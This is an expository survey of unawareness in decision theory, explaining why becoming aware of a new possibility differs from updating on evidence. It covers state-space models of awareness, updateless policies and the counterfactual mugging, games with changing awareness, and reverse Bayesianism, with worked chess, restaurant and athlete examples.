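# Unawareness, growing awareness and open-minded updatelessness

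## How does being unaware differ from being uncertain?

In decision theory and the theory of knowledge, a person is unaware of a possibility if she has not conceived of it. If she is uncertain about it, she has it in mind but does not know whether it is real. The standard theory of rational belief and choice handles uncertainty with probabilities, but nobody can assign a probability to something she has never thought of. This matters a great deal for an agent that commits to a plan, because it may later discover something relevant that it had not thought of when it committed.

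In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin mention a player who discovers a crucial rule in the middle of a game. Suppose the game is chess and the rule is en passant, which lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just moved two squares and landed beside it, as if that pawn had moved only one. Anna learned chess from a friend who never mentioned the rule. Ben once heard of it but suspects it was a joke, and gives it, say, a one-in-five chance of being real. Each is considering moving a pawn two squares, so that it lands beside an opponent's pawn. Ben can weigh the risk of losing the pawn against the benefit of the move, and he can plan his reply to the capture. Anna can do neither, because the rule has never occurred to her. If asked, she would say the pawn was safe, but not because she had judged the rule unlikely. When the opponent takes the pawn and shows them the rulebook,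 Ben raises his probability for the rule from one in five to near certainty, while Anna had not assigned it any probability before.

What counts as unawareness depends on what the notion is for. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count someone as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her current decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. On this definition, the people who decided on Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904 were unaware of one of the best reasons for building it, since the effect of coal on the climate became widely known only decades later. Someone who knows there is a Mexican restaurant round the corner but doesn't think of it when choosing where to eat is unaware too. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, distinguishes three senses of "aware": being able to entertain a possibility, attending to it at the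 moment, and having considered it in the reasoning at hand. He chooses the third, partly because it fits new scientific theories as well as everyday oversights. An agent's *awareness state* is the set of propositions (claims that can be true or false) that it can currently entertain, and its awareness grows when propositions are added to the set.

### Why unawareness is not a probability of zero

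Anna played as if she gave en passant a probability of zero, but Li's *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability* (2008) gives a reason not to describe her that way. Someone unaware of the claim that en passant is a rule is also unaware of the claim that it is not a rule. Probabilities can't treat the two claims alike in this way, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, so giving one zero means giving the other 1. Anna had not thought of en passant, so she could not have judged that it had no chance of being a rule.

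Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, showed how the symmetry makes an unaware person choose differently from someone who assigns the event a probability. In his example, a buyer is acquiring a firm that may face a costly lawsuit, and there are three otherwise identical contracts. Under contract 1 the buyer bears the cost of the suit. Under contract 2 the seller bears it. Under contract 3 the seller bears it too, but the buyer owes the seller extra compensation if there is no suit. A buyer who is certain there will be no suit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but avoids contract 3, since she expects to owe the compensation. A buyer who is certain there will be a suit is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 and avoids contract 1. A buyer who has never thought of the lawsuit is indifferent among all three, and no probability for the lawsuit would make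 an aware buyer indifferent among them.

The test would be hard to run. Li points out that asking people to rank bets on an event makes them aware of the event, so Schipper's buyer must have skimmed past the relevant clauses in a long document. Unawareness also often makes no visible difference to behavior. Li imagines an urn of red, black and white balls and a man, Alex, who is unaware of the red ones. He will bet that the next ball is black or white, just as he would if he had considered red and ruled it out. The difference can show when somebody tells him about the red balls, because he may then change his mind even about how likely black is compared with white.

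### Where conditionalization stops

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Bayesian account of rationality, credences should obey the laws of probability: none is negative, a certain truth gets 1, and the credence that one or other of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of their separate credences. An agent's *prior* consists of the probabilities it assigns before taking any of its evidence into account. *Conditionalization* is the standard rule for learning. When the agent learns E and nothing more, its new credence in any proposition A should be its old credence in A given E:

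P_new(A) = P(A and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than 0.

Romanovskiy illustrates the limits of conditionalization with a woman, Liudmila, who is guessing where her partner will take her for an anniversary dinner. She considers an Indonesian, a Surinamese and an Italian restaurant, is certain that it will be one of them, and gives each a credence of 1/3. To extend the example, suppose she learns that the Italian restaurant is closed that evening. The rule removes the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scales up the rest, so her credence in each of the other two restaurants becomes 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2.

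Now suppose that the Italian place is open after all, and that Liudmila's flatmate mentions overhearing talk of a Mexican restaurant. The trouble is quite general. Write X and Y for the possibilities an agent has listed, and suppose that it has credence 1 that X or Y is true. Then Z, which is incompatible with both, comes into view. By the addition rule,

P(X or Y or Z) = P(X or Y) + P(Z) = 1 + P(Z).

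No probability can exceed 1, so P(Z) has to be 0. Later evidence can't raise it. "Z and E" is never more probable than Z alone, so the numerator of the conditionalization formula is 0 whatever E is. Jeffrey conditionalization, a looser rule designed for evidence that leaves some doubt, gives the same result because it averages the agent's old conditional credences in Z, which are all 0. Romanovskiy points out that this would have given physicists a credence of 0 in Einstein's general theory of relativity when it was introduced, and kept it at 0 however well the theory did in experiments.

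Strictly speaking, conditionalization does not yield the zero, because Liudmila's old credences covered only three restaurants and contain no value for "Mexican" to put into the formula. The zero appears only if she adds the fourth restaurant to her list and keeps a total of 1 for the other three. To give the Mexican restaurant a credence above zero, she has to lower that total, and conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1. (If P(A) is 1, then P(A and E) equals P(E), so P(A and E)/P(E) is still 1.) So becoming aware of something is a different operation from learning that it is true. Steele and Stefánsson describe becoming aware as a revision of the space of possibilities. Macé and colleagues warn that an agent that revises its prior in their sense is specifying a new prior over its new awareness state, not conditionalizing.

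Romanovskiy objects to avoiding these complications by supposing that an ideal agent has a credence in every possible proposition from the start. Such an agent would need a kind of foreknowledge. Today's scientists, for example, would have to hold credences in theories that nobody has formulated yet. A theory of rationality that demands this is of little use for guiding or judging anyone.

### Expansion and refinement

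Liudmila's discovery of the Mexican restaurant is an *expansion*, because it adds a possibility incompatible with all those she had listed. If her flatmate had instead pointed out that Indonesian cooking includes Balinese and Javanese cuisines, "Indonesian" would have split in two. This is *refinement*, which draws a finer distinction within an old possibility. Refinement requires less change to her old credences, because she can divide the one-third credence she gave "Indonesian" between the two cuisines and leave the rest alone. But conditionalization doesn't determine how to divide it, because neither cuisine figured in her old credences.

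The same discovery can be an expansion for one person and a refinement for another, depending on what each had taken for granted. Steele and Stefánsson give an example, based on an Australian episode of the 1920s, of a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She overlooks the possibility that the moth will become a pest itself. Discovering this possibility is a refinement if her idea of the moth eating the cactus had left open what else it might eat, but an expansion if she had silently assumed that the moth would do no other harm.

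An agent that suspects its list of possibilities is incomplete can add a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the listed possibilities is true. An expansion is then formally a refinement of the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this works as a general description of unaware agents, some of whom don't suspect that anything is missing.

### Policies and the counterfactual mugging

An agent can choose its acts one at a time, or it can choose a *policy*, a plan for what to do in every situation it might face. The two methods can lead to different acts, as a thought experiment in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) shows.

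Omega is an imaginary being that is perfectly honest and can predict what people would do. It appears, says it tossed a fair coin that landed tails, and asks someone for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given that person $10,000, but only if they would have paid the $100 on tails. The choice has no other consequences, and Omega will never return.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
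|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | gain $10,000 | lose $100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The value of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But an agent that conditionalizes on tails has a credence of 0 in heads, so the $10,000 drops out of its calculation and it chooses between losing $100 and losing nothing. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* entry notes that agents following either of the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, refuse to pay at this point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. Causal decision theory rates an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory rates it by what it is evidence for. A binding contract made in advance, such as a promise to forfeit $1,000 to a third party for refusing, would solve the problem. Nesov's agent cannot make one, because it first hears of the game after the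 coin has landed.

An *updateless* agent pays because it follows the policy that is best by its prior, even where its evidence now favours another act. Dai (2009) first described such an agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. His decision algorithm starts with a list of programs, each standing for a way the world might be, and picks the output with the best expected results across the whole list. It never sets a world's probability to zero and rescales the others.

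Nesov asked his readers whether paying is rational but didn't settle the question. The argument for paying is that before the toss, anyone would want to be the sort of person who pays, and that sort of person pays when tails comes up. But the coin has already landed, and paying the $100 now gains nothing. Whether or not paying is rational, the only argument for it rests on a calculation made with the prior.

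That calculation depends on which possibilities the agent has thought of. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only while p is below about 33%. (Another commenter put the threshold at 9/29, or 31%, but that sum treats the $100 as $1,000.) Others replied that No-mega is far too unlikely to matter once Omega has actually appeared. They may well be right, but only an agent that has thought of No-mega can make that judgement about p. An agent that hasn't will value paying at $4,950 and refusing at nothing. If on reflection it would have set p at, say, one half, then paying was worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000, so it has bound itself to the worse policy.

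An agent that is merely uncertain has foreseen all the evidence it might receive, and its policy already includes a response to each piece. Ben can therefore decide before the game what he will do if his opponent captures en passant. Anna's policy has no response to the capture because she is unaware that it is possible. She might even discover a rule that forbids her planned move, and then, as Macé and colleagues observe, sticking to the plan gives her no guidance.

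An agent usually wants to guard against its own later changes of mind, and in the counterfactual mugging, binding itself beforehand is worth $4,950. But Li argues that an agent that expects to have thought of more possibilities by tomorrow has reason to leave the decision to tomorrow's preferences. Macé and colleagues propose letting an updateless agent revise the prior itself as its awareness grows. An agent that cannot do this is stuck with a policy that has all the gaps of its original prior.

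## Why do standard models of knowledge rule out unawareness?

Economists and computer scientists usually model knowledge with a *state space*, a set Ω whose members, the states, are complete descriptions of how things might be. A proposition is the set of states in which it is true, and its negation is the set of all the other states. At each state ω the agent considers some set of states possible, written P(ω). She knows a proposition E if E is true in all of them:

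K(E) = the set of states ω for which P(ω) lies inside E.

K(E) is itself a set of states, so it is also a proposition that the agent may or may not know. The same is true of ¬K(E), the proposition that she does not know E.

In the usual version of the model, the states fall into separate groups, and at each state, the agent considers possible all the states in its group and no others. If some state in the group lies outside E, she doesn't know E at any state in the group, so she knows that she doesn't know it. Economists call this *negative introspection*. It fits Ben, who knows that he doesn't know whether en passant is a real rule, but not Anna, who has never thought of en passant. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of someone who is having a house built and has not foreseen that city regulations forbid the driveway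 he wants. He doesn't know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know.

An obvious remedy is to drop the separate groups. Dekel and colleagues test it on a story in which Sherlock Holmes tells Watson that the dog did not bark and the cat did not howl last night. The dog would have barked at a human intruder (state a) and the cat would have howled at a canine one (state b), so the silence means that nobody came (state c). Watson understands a bark or a howl but misses the meaning of silence, so at c he still considers all three states possible. There he doesn't know that a human broke in, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, and so on at every level. If this counts as unawareness, the proposition "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the set {c}, because c is the only state at which he is in this condition. By the same test, Watson is never unaware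 of {c}, because he always knows that he doesn't know it. At c he is therefore unaware of a human intruder and yet aware of being unaware of one. This is a problem for the model because a person who is unaware of something can suspect that he has missed something but can't have in mind exactly what it is.

### The theorem and its proof

Dekel and colleagues showed that the trouble goes well beyond this example. They added an operator U to the state space, where U(E) is the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E. They did not define U in terms of knowledge. They only asked what follows if U and K meet these conditions for every proposition E:

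- *Plausibility*: if she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it.
- *KU introspection*: she never knows that she is unaware of E.
- *AU introspection*: if she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of E.
- *Necessitation*: she always knows Ω, the proposition that is true in every state.

Let E be the proposition that en passant is a rule, and suppose that Anna is unaware of E in some state.

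1. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of U(E), the proposition that she is unaware of E.
2. By plausibility, applied to U(E), she does not know that she does not know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, there is no state in which she knows U(E). "Anna does not know U(E)" is therefore true in every state, which makes it the proposition Ω.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, she does not know Ω. But by necessitation she does.

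So there is no such state, and since E could have been any proposition, Anna is never unaware of anything. In symbols, with ⊆ for "lies inside" and ∅ for the empty set,

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

The contradiction depends on treating all propositions that are true in every state as the same proposition. "Anna does not know that she is unaware of en passant" is then the same proposition as "a pawn is a pawn", which she knows.

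Giving up necessitation does not solve the problem. Dekel and colleagues replaced it with *monotonicity*, the condition that someone who knows E also knows whatever E implies, and found that an agent who is unaware of anything then knows nothing at all. They also tried a much weaker condition, that an agent who is aware of E knows trivial truths about it, such as that E implies E, and found that an agent who is unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, attributes the problem to necessitation and proposes a revised version that allows unawareness. Any such revision must still address the result about trivial truths, which is harder to dismiss because its condition applies only to things the agent has thought of.

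Dekel and colleagues blame a combination of two assumptions. *Real states* says that every proposition is either true or false in every state. *Event sufficiency* says that if two sentences are true in exactly the same states, the agent knows both or neither, and is aware of both or neither. They would rather drop real states. In the standard model, a state is both the analyst's description of the world and the agent's own, but Anna's descriptions should leave out en passant.

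### Must the conditions hold in every state?

In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, the philosophers Fritz and Lederman (2015) object that the proof requires the conditions to hold in every state of the model, while the arguments for those conditions concern only states that represent situations the model is meant to describe. Other states may only represent what somebody considers possible. For example, an analyst who models rational people who doubt one another's rationality has to include states in which they are irrational, without predicting that anyone will be.

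Steps 1 and 2 imply that Anna doesn't know that she doesn't know she is unaware of en passant. To represent that someone doesn't know a proposition, a model usually includes a state that she considers possible and where the proposition is false. In this case, Anna would know in that state that she is unaware of en passant, which KU introspection forbids. The contradiction disappears if the model may include such a state as a mere device, where KU introspection need not hold. Fritz and Lederman construct a model with three states, only one of which is real. Necessitation holds at all three, the other conditions hold at the real state, and the agent is unaware of something there.

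This reply to the theorem is sound, but Fritz and Lederman themselves point out another difficulty for state spaces. Suppose that anyone who is aware of "A and B" is aware of A and of B, and that anyone who is aware of a proposition is aware of its negation. If an agent is aware of some proposition E, she is also aware of Ω, because E is the same set of states as "E and Ω". She is then aware of the negation of Ω, which is the empty set. The empty set is the same set as "the empty set and F" for any proposition F, so she is aware of F too. An agent who is aware of any proposition is therefore aware of every proposition, and unlike the theorem, this argument needs its assumptions to hold at only one state.

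Fritz and Lederman avoid this conclusion by rejecting the rule about "A and B", at least where awareness means attending to something or having the concepts for it. In a state space all contradictions are the same proposition, so someone who has the concept of a sheep but not of a black hole can think of "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" by thinking of "there is a sheep and there is no sheep". Similarly, Anna would be aware of the proposition that en passant both is and is not a rule. Anyone who rejects this result needs either a finer notion of proposition or more than one state space.

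### Awareness as a filter on knowledge

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a model with the finer notion in 1988, ten years before the theorem. Their *awareness structures*, as Schipper (2014) describes them in *Unawareness*, keep a single state space but attach to each state a list of the sentences the agent is aware of there. Knowledge by the ordinary definition is called *implicit* knowledge. The agent knows a sentence *explicitly* if she knows it implicitly and it is on her list.

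Event sufficiency no longer holds, because two sentences can be true in exactly the same states while only one is on the list. Anna's list includes "a pawn is a pawn" but no sentence that mentions en passant. In every state, she doesn't know that she is unaware of en passant, so she knows this implicitly. She doesn't know it explicitly, because the sentence that expresses it isn't on her list. Necessitation therefore fails for explicit knowledge, and the proof fails at step 4.

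The list can contain any sentences, so the model can also represent an agent who has all the concepts she needs but can't work out whether a long formula is true. Schipper objects to implicit knowledge, writing that it is as if Newton had claimed to know the theory of relativity while regretting that he was not aware of it. Some authors describe implicit knowledge as what the agent would know if she became aware of the matter, but becoming aware often brings new information. When Anna becomes aware of en passant by reading the rulebook, she also learns that the rule is real, which she did not know even implicitly. Anna also can't use the model to reason about her own position, because seeing it would make her aware of the rule. The model is therefore better suited to an outside observer than to an agent choosing its own policy.

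### A lattice of state spaces

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) gives up real states instead. It replaces the single state space with a *lattice*, an ordered family of spaces in which richer spaces describe the world in a larger vocabulary.

For example, a model might have two spaces. The poorer space has two states, "the opponent wants a draw" and "the opponent wants to win". The richer space has four, because each of its states also specifies whether en passant is a rule. A *projection* maps each richer state to the poorer state left after erasing everything about en passant, so "draw, en passant" and "draw, no en passant" both project to "draw". Suppose the true state is "draw, en passant". Ben considers all four richer states possible, while Anna considers only the two poorer states possible. Both are uncertain about what the opponent wants, but only Ben is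 uncertain about the rule.

A proposition is now a set of states in one space and all the richer states that project into that set. "The opponent wants a draw" is true in three states, one poorer and two richer. "En passant is a rule" is true in two of the richer states and false in the other two. It is neither true nor false in the poorer states, because their vocabulary cannot express it. An agent is aware of a proposition if it is true or false in every state she considers possible.

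The sentence "Anna does not know that she is unaware of en passant" is true in all four richer states. But Anna considers only the poorer states possible, and in those the sentence is neither true nor false. So she doesn't know it, and there is no contradiction. Necessitation still holds in the sense that she knows the proposition that is true in all six states. Schipper adds that the spaces an agent can conceive of form a model she could use herself. Anna can reason with the poorer space without anyone telling her about en passant.

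Having several spaces is especially useful when people think about what others are aware of. Heifetz and colleagues imagine a firm worth 100 talers. A lawsuit would take 10 off its value and an innovation would add 10. The owner is aware only of the possible lawsuit, the buyer is aware only of the possible innovation, and each thinks that neither possibility has occurred to the other. To the owner the firm is worth 90 or 100, and to the buyer 100 or 110, so both are eager to trade at 100, and it is common knowledge that both are willing. In standard models such a trade is impossible between people who know what they know and are never certain of anything false. Representing it takes four spaces, including one with neither the lawsuit nor the innovation, where each of them places the other. (Fritz and Lederman also obtain speculative trade with a single space, so the example doesn't settle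 which kind of model is better.)

The lattice still idealizes its agents. An agent who is aware of some facts is aware of everything she could say by combining them, and she draws every logical consequence of what she knows. She is also never certain of anything false, which makes the model a poor fit for Anna. Anna is sure that her opponent can't take the pawn, and she understands the sentence "my opponent can take the pawn". If the poorer space described whether the pawn was safe, the model would require her to leave open the possibility that it was not. Galanis's *Unawareness of Theorems* uses several state spaces to study mistakes that an otherwise rational person makes because she is unaware of a theorem.

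These basic models also do not represent an agent who wonders whether she is aware of everything. The conditions in the theorem allow such doubts, since KU introspection only rules out knowing of a specific proposition that one is unaware of it. Schipper describes a 2013 model by Halpern and Leandro Rêgo that represents these doubts by combining features of awareness structures and lattices. Work on belief also builds on the lattice. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper 2025) uses a poorer and a richer space to study how probabilities should change when awareness grows.

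### Games in which awareness changes

Game theorists draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree whose branches are the possible moves. A *history* is the sequence of moves so far, and a player's *information set* contains the histories she considers possible at that point. In an ordinary game, every player has the whole tree in mind. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013), in *Dynamic unawareness and rationalizable behavior*, define *generalized extensive-form games*, which have a family of trees. One tree is the fullest, and the others are made by removing moves from it. A player's information set may lie in a poorer tree than the one containing the actual history. At each history, the tree containing a player's information set represents what she is aware of, and the histories in the set represent what she has learned.

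Schipper illustrates this with a story by Yossi Feinberg, simplified here. Alice, a baker, has to deliver pastries to Bob's coffee shop on Monday. That morning Bob notices unexpected roadwork that is likely to delay her, and he can call her to arrange a later delivery. If he doesn't call, Alice's information set lies in a tree without the roadwork, and she acts as if that tree were the whole game. If he calls, her information set lies in the richer tree, which includes the roadwork. Bob has the richer tree in mind either way, so he can work out how she will act in both cases.

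Other models of such games, including Feinberg's, keep the information set in the same tree as the history and record awareness separately. Schipper objects that a player's information set can then contain histories she has never conceived of, which brings back the problem with implicit knowledge.

Unawareness also makes it harder to predict how people will play. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, and the usual explanation for how players know those strategies is that they learned them from experience. But a player who has just discovered a move can't have learned from experience how others use it. Heifetz and colleagues therefore rely on *rationalizability*, in which players try to interpret one another's past moves as sensible choices. When Bob's call makes Alice aware of the roadwork, she should ask what he hoped to gain by telling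 her. A player's motive for raising awareness or not can matter a good deal. In a market model that Schipper describes, two competing sellers may both keep quiet about a harmful effect of their products that consumers have never thought of, because mentioning it would shrink the market. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) defines a version of rationalizability for more cautious players.

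These games assume a modeler who can draw every tree in advance and decide which moves make which players aware of what. The modeler can also list what Alice would do at each of her information sets, with or without the call. But Alice, like Anna, can plan only for what she has conceived of, and Bob decides whether she will be able to plan for the roadwork.

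## How should probabilities change when a new possibility appears?

When Bob's call makes Alice aware of the roadwork, a model with several game trees shows what she can now think about, but not how likely she should think a delay is or whether she should change her other probabilities. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed a rule that much of the later work builds on or attacks. Under this rule, becoming aware of something new leaves the probability ratios among the old possibilities unchanged. If someone thought rain twice as likely as snow before it occurred to her that it might hail, she should still think so afterwards.

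### Building states from acts and consequences

The state spaces described so far start from a list of states. Karni and Vierø instead construct states from the acts an agent could take and the consequences those acts could have. Each state is a function that assigns one consequence to every act. For example, *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) describes an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. He has thought of two consequences: he will be ready to compete next month, or not until next year. Since he has two acts, taking the painkiller or not, there are four states.

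| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If he takes the drug | next month | next month | next year | next year |
| If he abstains | next month | next year | next month | next year |

In general, *m* acts and *n* consequences give *n* to the power *m* states. If the athlete realizes that he might never compete again, he has three consequences and 3² = 9 states. In this change, called an expansion, the four old states remain and five are added in which at least one of the acts ends his career.

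Suppose instead that he discovers a third act, such as having an operation. Each state must then also specify what the operation would lead to, so each of the four old states splits into two new ones, giving 2³ = 8 states in total. Because it splits the old states, this change is a refinement.

Karni and Vierø also cover cases where an agent has thought of an act and a consequence, believes the act can't lead to the consequence, and then discovers that it can. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the disease. Their mistake was to give a link between them zero probability, rather than to be unaware of it. Conditionalization can't raise a probability of zero, so Karni and Vierø apply their rule here as well.

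### From consistent preferences to constant ratios

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. They assume that at each level of awareness, the agent ranks bets on the states by expected utility, which is the sum over all states of the probability of the state times the utility of what the bet pays there. An agent's ranking of all such bets reveals a unique set of probabilities. Three further axioms link the rankings before and after awareness grows:

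- *Invariant risk preferences*: the agent's ranking of lotteries with known odds over the old consequences stays the same.
- *Awareness consistency*: if two bets pay the same as each other in every new state, the agent ranks them as she did before the discovery.
- *Projection consistency*: when a new act splits the old states, the agent ranks bets on the resulting groups of states as she ranked the same bets on the states they came from.

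Dominiak and Tserenjigmid later showed that the axiom about lotteries follows from the others, as Karni and colleagues report. Anyone who rejects the rule therefore has to give up expected utility or one of the two consistency axioms.

To illustrate awareness consistency with invented numbers, suppose the athlete gives his four states credences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One bet pays $30 in state 1 and another pays $40 in state 2, and neither pays anything otherwise. Each has an expected value of $12, so he is indifferent if he cares only about expected value. Then he realizes that his career might be over. Neither bet pays anything in the five new states, so he should remain indifferent. This is possible only if state 1 is still four-thirds as likely as state 2.

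The general proof works in the same way. Let S be the set of old states and take any two bets, f and g, that pay the same in all the new states. The terms for the new states cancel, so the agent now weakly prefers f to g exactly when

Σ P_new(s) × U(f(s)) ≥ Σ P_new(s) × U(g(s)), summing over the old states s.

Dividing both sides by P_new(S), the total credence now in the old states, doesn't change which side is larger, and it turns the weights into probabilities that add up to 1. By awareness consistency, these probabilities rank all bets on the old states exactly as the old credences did. Only one set of probabilities can produce that ranking, so for every old state s,

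P_old(s) = P_new(s) / P_new(S).

The right-hand side is the formula for conditionalizing on S. If the athlete gives the new states a total of 0.2, the old states keep 0.8 of what they had:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Five new states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | none |
| After the discovery | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.20 in total |
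| After, conditional on the old states | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

The agent adds the new possibilities and scales down the probabilities of the old ones. Conditionalizing on the old states would undo this by removing the new possibilities and scaling the old probabilities back up, which is why Karni and Vierø call the rule *reverse Bayesianism*.

The rule is stricter about refinements. If the athlete thinks of the operation, his eight states form four pairs, one for each old state. The pairs cover every possibility, so their probabilities must add up to 1. If the ratios between the pairs are unchanged, those probabilities must be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. He can choose only how to divide each pair's probability between its two states.

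Awareness consistency is plausible when the discovery doesn't affect which old states are more likely, but philosophers have produced counterexamples in which it does. Where the axiom holds, it gives an agent's policy some stability, because two policies that would do equally well in all the new states keep their old ranking. The discovery can therefore give the agent a reason to switch from one policy to another only if the two would perform differently in some new state.

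### How much should the new possibilities receive?

The axioms didn't require the athlete to give the new states a total credence of 0.2. If he had given them 0.5, his credences in the old states would have been 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and conditionalizing on the old states would still have given his original credences. The same is true of any total below 1. The axioms also don't determine how he should divide the total among the five new states.

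Karni and Vierø acknowledge this but reply that ordinary Bayesianism also specifies only how to update a prior, not what the prior should be. The comparison is fair, but an ordinary Bayesian has to make a free choice only once, at the start. An agent with growing awareness has to make one at every discovery, and its decision may depend on that choice. For example, an agent that has just thought of No-mega can satisfy reverse Bayesianism by giving it a probability of 1%, which favors paying Omega, or 60%, which favors refusing.

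Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, narrow the gap by also assuming that the consequence of one act is statistically independent of the consequences of the others. Suppose the athlete initially believes that he can't be ready next month without the drug, and that the drug has a 50% chance of getting him ready. Only states 2 and 4 are possible, with probability 0.5 each. He then learns that he has a 20% chance of being ready next month even if he abstains. Reverse Bayesianism reduces states 2 and 4 to 0.4 each. Independence divides the remaining 0.2 in the same proportion as before between the drug working and not working, so states 1 and 3 get 0.1 each.

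The assumption determines how to divide the new probability, but the 20% itself has to be estimated separately. It is also a poor assumption for this athlete, because if his injury is mild enough to heal within a month by itself, it would probably heal with the drug too. Most of the 20% should therefore go to state 1. Chakravarty and colleagues accept that independence often fails. For example, whether someone would contract HIV from sharing needles and whether they would contract it from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. In such cases, the agent also needs to know how strongly the consequences are correlated.

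### Discoveries that rule out old possibilities

In the 2013 model, every state the agent considered possible before a discovery remains possible afterwards. Karni and colleagues drop this assumption because some discoveries refute old beliefs while introducing new ideas. For example, physicists once thought that light travelled through a substance called aether. Michelson and Morley looked for the differences in the speed of light that the aether should have caused and found none. Their result counted against states physicists had considered possible and led to theories they had not yet conceived.

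The revised axiom applies only to bets that differ in states the agent considers possible both before and after the discovery. The ratios between the probabilities of these states stay the same, while the probabilities of some other states fall to zero. In the original version of the athlete's story, he starts with probability 0.5 on state 2 and 0.5 on state 4. Then he discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will need rehabilitation and can't compete next month, and he may never compete again. State 2 is therefore impossible. State 4 remains possible, as does a new state in which the drug would end his career but abstaining would have him ready next year.

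Only one old state survives, so there is no ratio to preserve, and the athlete may divide his credence between the two states however he likes. The rule offers less guidance when a discovery rules out more of the old states. Karni and colleagues add that the states an agent rules out depend on its own theory of what it has found. For instance, some people took modern genetics to refute Lamarck's idea that organisms pass on traits acquired during their lives, while others thought the two were compatible.

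The athlete could also add the new states first and then conditionalize to remove the impossible ones. He can end up with the same credences either way, but the timing matters if he has to decide whether to take the drug between the two steps. After the first step, he still gives some probability to the drug getting him ready next month, so he might take it. After the second, taking it can't do better than abstaining.

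### Can anyone observe whether an agent follows the rule?

According to Chakravarty and colleagues, Chambers and Hayashi (2018) objected that when a new consequence appears, the model makes no definite prediction about choices among the acts that are actually available. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) retell Chambers and Hayashi's example of a student choosing between two economics PhD programs, A and B. She thinks either could lead to a job at a research university or a teaching college, then realizes she could also end up in the private sector.

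Each of her four original states specifies a job after A and a job after B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gave each state a probability of 0.25, so program A was equally likely to lead to research or teaching. She now gives 0.2 to a new state, in which A leads to research and B to the private sector, and lowers each old state to 0.2. The ratios among the old states are unchanged, but the probability that A leads to research has risen from 0.5 to 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the probability that it leads to teaching has fallen to 0.4.

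Her choice of program depends only on how likely each job is after A and after B. She can make A more or less attractive without violating reverse Bayesianism by choosing which states receive the new probability. An observer who sees only her choice of program may therefore be unable to tell whether she followed the rule. Bets on whole states would reveal more, but nobody could settle them, because she will never find out where the other program would have led.

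Schipper answers that the critique applies to how Karni and Vierø construct their states, not to reverse Bayesianism itself. If the states were the possible colors of a ball drawn from an urn, people could bet on them directly, and their bets would show whether the ratios had changed. The rule is therefore not untestable in general. But the student's case shows that preserving the ratios among one set of possibilities can change the ratios among another, so an agent has to decide which possibilities the rule should apply to.

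### Do the arguments for conditionalization carry over?

Philosophers have defended conditionalization by arguing that agents who violate it make worse decisions or have less accurate credences. (A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 in a truth or to 0 in a falsehood.) In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew adapts six of these arguments to awareness growth. The original arguments all support conditionalization, but the adapted versions support different rules from one another, and none supports reverse Bayesianism for expansions.

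One approach is to compare plans for updating before the evidence arrives. An agent can calculate how well each plan would do in each possible world, and conditionalization has the highest expected value, whether the agent cares about good decisions or accurate credences. But the agent needs to know what it would learn in each world, and it can't list what it might become aware of, because listing a possibility requires already being aware of it. The argument therefore doesn't constrain the new credences, a result Pettigrew calls *Anything Goes*. Someone else could do the calculation for the agent, using credences that extend its old ones to the new propositions. This would show that the agent should keep its old credences, but Pettigrew objects that this calculation already assumes the old credences are the right standard.

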